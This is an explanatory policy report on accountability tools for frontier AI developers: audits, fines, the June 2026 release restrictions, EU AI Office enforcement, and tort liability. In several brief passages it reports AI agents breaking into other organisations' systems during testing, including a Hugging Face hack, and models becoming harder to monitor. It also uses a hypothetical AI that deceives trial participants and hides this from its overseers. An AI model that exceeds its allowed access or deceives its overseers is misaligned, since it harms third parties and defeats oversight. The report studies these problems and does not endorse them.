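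Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 23 per cent. This suggests that being named made a difference, but the researchers had no earlier results for these two and could not know what any of the five companies would have done without the audit. The named companies may also have improved more on this test than at recognising people in general.

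IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Amazon suspended police use of its program that year, amid nationwide protests over policing. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw features that inferred gender and other personal traits. The audit had added to public criticism of the technology, but it was one of several influences on these decisions.

The companies had neither chosen nor paid the researchers, who could test the products from outside and publish what they liked. Audits of frontier developers cannot fully copy this arrangement, because judging a developer's security or internal use of its models requires information that only the developer has. Illinois's audits have not begun, so there is no similar evidence on whether they change what developers do.

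### Are there enough good auditors?

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned California legislators that audits were costly and that the audit industry was still developing. METR spent a long time at Anthropic to answer just one question about one company. Auditing every large developer in full would take many skilled people, and the developers compete to hire them.

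Regulation could add to the shortage. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If auditors' fees covered all of that and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this more easily than a small nonprofit.

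On the other hand, few companies are large frontier developers, so Illinois does not need hundreds of auditors. Better pay may also attract more of them. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed scheme than it could use, but they were already qualified. The bigger worry is that an auditor with only three possible clients will depend on each too much to risk offending it. This strengthens the case for paying auditors from a central fund.

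Auditors also lack agreed standards to judge companies against, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but none of these specifies how safe a frontier model should be. California's AB 1405 calls for auditors to use recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

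Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to learn what standards should look like was to try out a testing system, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory outside testing modelled on aviation safety, with the power to block dangerous releases. Illinois's audits are less demanding. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised even if there is no agreement on what counts as a safe model, so the first audits need not wait for better standards. Decisions to block a release would depend much more on those standards.

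The most serious objection is that a weak audit could be worse than none if it leads a hospital to relax its own checks. Both California laws require official statements that the state does not endorse the systems or auditors concerned, but a busy buyer may never read them. It would help more if auditors could say plainly and publicly what they did not examine.

Anthropic's proposal, as the Assembly committee describes it, would give evaluators more freedom to speak publicly than the Illinois Act does. Evaluators would publish their own reviews, say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and important, and be free to criticise how the developer treated them, as long as they protected confidential information. Under the Illinois Act, the developer redacts and publishes the report, and the auditor has no express right to tell the public that something important is missing.

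## Fines and release restrictions imposed by governments

An auditor can report that a developer skipped a promised test, but only a government can fine the developer or order its model off the market. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated the decision to break a rule as a calculation of gains and expected losses. A fine deters a company that reasons this way if

*pF* > *G*

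where *p* is the chance that the company has to pay, *F* is the size of the fine and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose a developer saves $20 million by releasing a model without the biological-weapons test that its safety framework promises. If the developer is certain to be caught, any fine above $20 million makes skipping the test unprofitable. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $200 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average.

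The developer pays only if someone discovers the missing test, the authorities bring a case, and they win it. If the chances of these steps are 30, 50 and 60 per cent, *p* is only 9 per cent, and the fine has to exceed about $222 million. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve that figure, so good disclosure rules and audits make every fine more effective.

Companies sometimes break rules without deciding to. A developer may miss a reporting deadline because nobody there was responsible for meeting it, though the prospect of a fine may persuade it to make someone responsible.

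### What the laws punish

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. New York and Illinois cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature originally passed caps of $10 million and $30 million.

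| Law | Maximum fine | What can trigger it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or file a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking the company's own safety framework | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Similar breaches | Attorney general |
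| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Similar breaches, and skipping the yearly audit from 2028 | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the Act's rules for these models, failing to answer an information request, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a demand to reduce risk | European Commission, through its AI Office |

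Private individuals cannot sue under the Illinois Act. A patient who suspects that a developer violated its framework can complain to the attorney general, but whether that office brings a case depends on its budget and priorities.

The maximum European fine rises with the size of the company, and the same cap applies to obstruction and to the original breach. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing an information request can itself be fined. A developer therefore cannot withhold evidence of a serious breach and face only a token fine for refusing to hand it over. The Commission must, however, show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

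### Ten minutes of revenue

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A fine of 3 per cent of that annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of revenue.

If this company saves $20 million by skipping the test, a single $1 million fine cannot deter it, even if the fine is certain. A $1.5 billion fine, the European maximum, would deter it as long as the chance of paying is above 1.3 per cent. But skipping the test could also get the model to market two weeks earlier and bring in an extra $200 million. In that case, even the European maximum would not deter the company at the 9 per cent chance in the earlier example, because the expected fine is only $135 million.

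The fixed American caps are a larger share of revenue for smaller companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, compared with 0.002 per cent for the $50 billion company.

These are all maximum fines. State penalties depend on the severity of the violation, and the Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so most actual fines would probably be lower. The European maximum is also based on revenue rather than profit, so a company that spends everything it earns on computing power would have to borrow or raise $1.5 billion to pay it.

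Comparing one fine with one year's revenue leaves out several other costs, including fines for repeated violations. If the developer skips the test for 20 models and courts count each as a separate violation, Illinois and New York could each seek $58 million and California $20 million. The total of $136 million is still much less than the $400 million the company saved. A court might instead treat all 20 skipped tests as one violation.

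An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could cost far more than a fine. If a court took a model off sale for a month and that model earned a fifth of the company's revenue, the company could lose about $830 million in sales. It may also lose customers and staff who no longer trust it, and its executives and engineers have to spend time answering investigators. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's first "simple" request for information was more complicated than its title suggested.

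All of these consequences help deter breaches, but the low odds of detection weaken their effect. The odds also vary widely between breaches. Anyone can see that a developer has failed to publish a transparency report, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell that it ran a test carelessly. A company that responds only to fines would publish its documents on time and skimp on the work behind them.

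### Fining a risk before anyone is hurt

Most of the breaches in the table can occur without injuring anyone. Because skipped tests are more common than disasters, fines for these breaches give a government more opportunities to correct bad habits.

The right fine for a risk is difficult to set, but in theory it should equal the expected harm divided by the chance that the company pays. Suppose skipping a safety test raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one in 1,000. The expected harm is $1 million, and if the state penalises one in four such breaches, the fine should be $4 million. A company facing that fine would run the test whenever it cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent.

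If skipping the test raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100, the fine should be $40 million. Nobody can reliably tell whether the increase is that large for a frontier model. METR could not robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe.

The three states largely avoid this problem by punishing things that are easier to prove, such as a missing report, a false statement or a broken promise. An attorney general can show that a company skipped a promised test without showing that anyone was in danger. But the penalties may not match the danger, since a careful developer can be fined for filing a report late while a reckless one that promised very little may owe nothing.

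The EU goes further by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission could therefore fine a company that did too little, but it would have to establish what would have been enough. The Code of Practice helps because it describes practices that most of the relevant companies have accepted, but it leaves a lot to judgement.

Very large fines for risk can also backfire by putting pressure on companies to find no danger, as Anthropic's old pause commitment did. Regulators can reduce this problem by punishing concealment and missing tests more severely than bad results that a company reports promptly.

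### The June 2026 release restrictions

A government can also stop a company from releasing a model or make it withdraw one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that Latham & Watkins describes as setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

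On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which are normally used to keep sensitive technology from foreign users. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A withdrawal like Anthropic's can cost far more than a state fine. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earned a third of it from two models, withdrawing them for 19 days would put about $870 million in sales at risk. Some customers would use the company's older models, reducing the loss, but others might switch to a competitor and stay there.

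The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, which is a reasonable description of how developers are likely to see it. A company that has watched the government withdraw a competitor's models can hardly treat a request to delay its own as optional. However, the order does not require a licence for release, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in response to a request.

A formal licensing system would usually give developers published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal. If the government can block releases without these, companies have the burden of a licence with few of its protections. The public also cannot tell whether a model was held back for a good reason. In November 2026 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not release details of how the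 framework works. The government was using a powerful tool to hold developers to account while giving outsiders little opportunity to question its decisions.

The best argument for letting governments restrict a model's release in an emergency is speed. A court might take years to decide on a fine, and a dangerous model could cause harm within days. But the power is easier to defend if an independent body reviews each use soon afterwards.

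Withdrawal also has practical limits. It works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because no order to the developer can retrieve every copy of a model whose weights people have downloaded. A hospital that relies on a withdrawn model may lose its software overnight, so it needs a backup. Taking models off the market also does nothing about those still in testing, as OpenAI's models were when they hacked Hugging Face.

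### What the EU's AI Office has done

The EU AI Office could only engage informally with developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in the first months will affect whether developers take the Code of Practice seriously.

The Office can now demand information, test models, require a company to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the Office still prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, and may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough. Rules took effect on 10 August for how the Office evaluates models, appoints independent experts and hears a company's defence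 before fining it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, says companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions. The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

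The European Commission took a harder public tone in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October the Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had entered other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

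Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had put pressure on developers but had announced no fine or recall.

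A fine over these incidents would face a serious legal obstacle, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's case would be stronger if the same weaknesses affected models that the companies had released in Europe.

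The Office also has to check what companies tell it. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

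Since July 2026 the EU has also had direct powers over some finished AI products. These include products built by the same company that made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and AI features in very large online platforms. The Commission can inspect the companies, accept binding commitments from them, fine them and impose further penalties that accumulate until they comply. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A longer period makes a fine more likely, because evidence of a hidden breach may take years to emerge. The hospital's note-summarising software would fall outside these powers, because a different company made the base model.

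### No state fines yet

No US state is publicly known to have collected a fine under a frontier AI law. Of the three such laws, only California's is in force in 2026. The state's November suit against OpenAI cites unfair-competition and nuisance law instead of that law, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

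The absence of fines is hard to interpret. Developers may be complying, officials may not know about violations, or cases may still be in preparation. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and lawsuits are slow. No court has yet decided how to count violations or how to judge whether a company broke a vaguely worded framework.

### What workplace inspections achieved

Workplace safety offers better evidence on enforcement, though from outside AI. For years, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the employers it inspected in high-hazard industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen.

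Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and their cost fell by 26 per cent. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or company survival. Because the agency chose which workplaces to inspect at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to inspectors picking workplaces that were about to improve anyway. The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from fines rather than from inspectors pointing out hazards.

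Publicizing penalties can extend their effect to companies that nobody inspects. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened after penalties just above and just below the cutoff. The violations were about equally serious in both groups, but penalties above the cutoff were much more likely to lead to a press release.

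After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid a damaging reaction from their workers.

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator could inspect all of them every year. It would make more sense to randomly select the models, tests or records to examine than the companies to inspect, so that companies could not prepare only the material they expected to show. Inspectors would need more expertise than in most workplaces, because a biological-weapons test that is too easy may look sound, unlike a saw with a missing guard.

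The improvement that came from inspectors pointing out hazards could carry over to AI companies, because even a rich company may want to fix a weakness it didn't know about. Fear of fines would probably not have the same effect on them unless the fines grew with the company. It would also be harder to tell whether inspections were working, because Levine and colleagues could count injuries at hundreds of workplaces, while there are only a handful of AI developers and there have been no catastrophes so far.

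Publicity might work well on AI developers because they compete for a small number of researchers, who can leave for another company if they lose confidence in their employer. Each announcement could have less effect than in Johnson's study, though, because journalists already cover the leading AI companies closely, while a local factory's safety record rarely makes the news without a press release.

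Employees and customers would still learn more from an official finding than from a watchdog's allegation, because the state would have examined evidence that outsiders cannot see. California could, at little cost, name any developer it finds has broken SB 53 and publish what the developer did. The annual incident summaries are anonymised, so readers cannot use them to identify these developers.

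## When courts make AI companies pay for harm

A fine goes to the state, so the patient who reacted to penicillin has to sue if she wants someone to cover her hospital bill and lost wages. She would use tort law, which lets people claim compensation from those who wrongfully injure them. Lawsuits can also prevent injuries, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it.

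### What the patient has to prove

Suppose that one company both trained the model and sold the note-summarising software, so that we can set aside which company should pay. According to *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a patient who sues for negligence has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it acted unreasonably, and that this caused her injury.

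People who are physically hurt can usually show that the company owed them a duty of care. In 1916 New York's highest court held that Buick owed this duty to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer, and other states followed. So it does not matter that the patient never bought the software. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that courts are likely to expect more of developers than of ordinary users, because developers are experts.

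Breach is much harder to prove, because the patient has to name a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take and that would have prevented her injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares this to a car crash, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether the company should have released the model. A company that ran all the usual tests could win even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

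The patient could instead claim that the software was a defective product, for example because a safer design was feasible or the company gave no adequate warning. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Even if this software counts as one, a single missing allergy may not make it defective, because a program that omits one allergy in 10,000 might still be more reliable than a tired doctor.

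She must also prove causation. The company can argue that the doctor would have missed the allergy in the original record too. Her lawyers may not be able to reproduce the error, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and the company may have changed it since. If someone deliberately bypassed the safeguards, the company could argue that this person's act broke the chain of causation.

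A complaint from October 2026 shows how difficult it could be to prove that an AI system caused harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a woman's parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she used to reduce her anti-seizure medication before she died. They will have to show that she followed the schedule and that it caused her death.

If the patient wins, she receives compensatory damages, which are meant to put her back where she was before the injury. A court can add punitive damages if the company was malicious, reckless or fraudulent. People who suffer only financial losses often get nothing in a negligence case, because courts usually limit such claims to physical injury and property damage.

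### Disclosures and audits as evidence

NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) notes that people harmed by AI may never sue because they do not realise, or cannot prove, that an AI system led to the harm. Disclosures and audits can help them trace the cause.

If the company's published test results show that its summaries sometimes omit allergies, the patient can use those results to prove that the company could foresee her injury. If the company also promised to test every new version and skipped this one, the promise is evidence of what reasonable care required. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise argues that when frontier developers acknowledge catastrophic risks and publicly commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care.

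The company can use the same kinds of documents in its defence. An audit might show that its tests were sound, and a published warning might show that it told hospitals to check the original record. *Catastrophic Liability* concludes that transparency reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. But the Future Society, a nonprofit that responded to NTIA's consultation, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape liability.

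Lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because a test that reveals a danger is evidence that the company knew about it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls some of tort law's effects "actively perverse" and finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Compulsory tests and audits reduce the problem because companies can no longer protect themselves by avoiding them.

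### Negligence and strict liability

In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand expressed due care as a formula. A company should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose that without any precautions, the note-summarising software would cause $8 million worth of injuries a year. The company has three options:

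| Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented each year | Is it due care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests on real notes | $1 million | $5 million | Yes |
| A new software check that only the company knows how to build | $0.5 million | $2 million | Yes, but a court may never learn of it |
| A second doctor to read every note | $3 million | $0.8 million | No |

Under negligence, the company runs the standard tests. If no outsider knows the new check is possible, the company can skip it without losing a lawsuit, and patients bear the remaining $3 million of harm.

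Under strict liability, the company pays for every injury its software causes, however careful it was. It now builds the new check, because spending $0.5 million saves it $2 million in compensation. The combined cost of precautions and injuries falls from $4 million to $2.5 million. The company still doesn't hire the second doctor, because paying for the remaining injuries is cheaper than preventing them.

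Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, favours strict liability partly because it rewards companies for finding new safeguards, while negligence requires only well-established ones. Strict liability also spares courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. The patient would still have to prove that the software caused her injury.

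The choice of rule can also decide whether the company sells the product. Suppose the software earns $2 million a year before safety costs and compensation. The company makes $1 million under negligence but loses $0.5 million under strict liability, so under strict liability it stops selling. This is the right outcome if the $2 million is the software's full value. But if hospitals and patients gain another $1 million that the company cannot charge for, society loses a useful product.

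In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) worry about this effect on innovation, according to Weil's reply. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than let companies leave injured people to bear the costs. Subsidies are better targeted in principle, but they rely on a government to identify which products deserve them.

Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, which are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks courts could extend this category to training and deploying advanced AI systems that nobody can reliably predict or control. Using AI to summarise medical notes would be a poor fit, because ordinary care might make it safe enough. Ramakrishnan argues, with qualifications, that negligence should be the main basis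 of liability for foundation models, partly because it is the most flexible kind of tort claim.

### When liability works worse than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has an advantage when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, because it lets them choose the precautions. It can also be cheaper to run, since courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too. The first advantage applies to AI, because developers know far more about their models than officials do.

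The rest of Shavell's account favours regulation. Liability deters too little when a company can escape being sued, for example because the harm is spread thinly over many people or takes years to appear. An AI-assisted cyberattack might leave no trace of which model the attackers used.

Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. If the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payment is only $5 million. The developer would therefore reject a $20 million safeguard that removed the risk completely, even though the safeguard is worth five times its cost. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because it cannot make a company pay more than it has.

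Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together. According to Weil, Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil thinks tort law can handle catastrophic risk if courts make companies pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, the court would award punitive damages for the larger risk.

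In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

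Current US law makes such an award unlikely. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to one. Weil argues that legislation is a more likely route than a court ruling and would give companies advance warning.

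A more basic problem is that the proposal depends on "warning shots", smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. If 1,000 of them occur for every $1 trillion catastrophe, each award needs to cover $1 billion of the catastrophic risk, which a large developer could pay. If only ten occur, each award needs to cover $100 billion, and a developer worth $50 billion would go bankrupt. Weil accepts that in the second case punitive damages would probably not work and some form of approval before release might be necessary.

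AISI's tests in July 2026 showed that near misses happen. But nobody appears to have suffered a loss in those tests, so there would be no compensation claim to which a court could add punitive damages.

Companies might also learn to prevent the warning shots without reducing the larger risk. For example, a developer could train a model to stop lying in clinical trials without changing how it behaves when the stakes are higher. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He proposes basing punitive damages heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one, but a jury may have little evidence about that.

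Juries would also struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury has more information because it has seen how the system failed. This is true, but a regulator can revise a rule, while a jury's mistaken estimate could cost one company billions of dollars.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules closer to the law on nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable for certain critical AI incidents, but the law would cap what they owe so that they can buy insurance. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would reduce liability further by protecting certified developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their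 models. California rejected a similar defence when it amended SB 813.

### Rulings, settlements and complaints

Most of the early lawsuits concern chatbots and their users' mental health. The most important early ruling came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with them. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

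The ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove that the app was defective and had caused the boy's death, but it did not decide either claim. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families without disclosing the terms. A settlement can compensate a family, but it sets no precedent and leaves open whether the company would have lost.

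OpenAI has faced many allegations in court. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing the company, announced three more negligence suits in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced his son that someone with his character would suffer.

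State governments have also sued OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states have the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The eight suits are therefore not independent assessments of the evidence. The states allege, among other things, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. California's November suit concerns OpenAI's agents.

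### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, a question American courts are still working out. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker is strictly liable if a defect causes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. The patient would not have to prove that the company was careless, but she would still have to show that the software was defective.

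The directive makes this easier. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, as long as she shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

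In most cases, companies can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can remove this defence. AI developers may rely on it when a model behaves in a way that no known test would have revealed. Companies cannot claim under the directive, so a business hacked by an AI agent would need another legal basis.

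A second law would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove claims based on fault, including against businesses that use AI. The Commission decided to withdraw the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The 2026 agent incidents have revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), says that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, see gaps in the law. He adds that people and businesses in Europe are not fully protected when companies' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, says the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act mainly sets rules for companies, and the fines for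 breaking them do not compensate victims.

### The federal debate in the United States

The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would be more effective, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 9 October 2026 a new White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", or face unspecified consequences.

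Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. Few precedents establish who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful a developer has to be. The administration's approach therefore relies on rules that courts may take years to work out, while companies have to decide now how much to spend on safety.

Some members of Congress want to write those rules themselves. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for AI companies to pay when reckless design causes serious harm. His planned bill would also make users liable for reckless deployment and apply criminal penalties for hacking, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the bill by the next day, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers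 say* (2026).

Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a recklessness standard could leave the penicillin patient no better off. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that Congress should make developers strictly liable. He also warned that criminal hacking laws may be hard to apply, because legislators wrote them for people and they often require proof of intent.

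The AI LEAD Act of 2025, an earlier bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. Injured people and attorneys general could sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings or broken promises, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

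In September, Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would work more like regulation than a lawsuit, because officials could act before anyone was injured. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Because tort law is mostly state law, a broadly worded override could block the lawsuits on which the administration relies.

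A 2025 bill from Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis would do roughly the opposite of Trahan's. It would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). This would encourage disclosure, but a developer could disclose a serious weakness and still be protected from lawsuits by people injured because of it. The bill has become less likely to pass since Democrats won both chambers in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing.

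### Whether liability prevents harm

The evidence here comes from outside AI. Several American states have limited the damages patients can recover from careless doctors and hospitals, which lets researchers check whether care got worse when liability fell.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. They used standard measures of avoidable complications to compare hospitals in those states with hospitals in states without new caps. Patient safety gradually declined after the caps, which suggests the threat of lawsuits had encouraged hospitals to take care.

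Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, reached a less favourable conclusion about liability. Active-duty members of the US military could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but relatives treated in the same hospitals could. Hospital spending was about 5 per cent lower on patients who could not sue, and their health was not measurably worse. The extra spending on patients who could sue seems to have protected doctors from lawsuits without helping patients.

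Both findings could be right. Frakes and Gruber's comparison would detect an unnecessary scan that a doctor orders for one patient, but not the benefit of better hospital hygiene, because hygiene protects everyone, including people who cannot sue.

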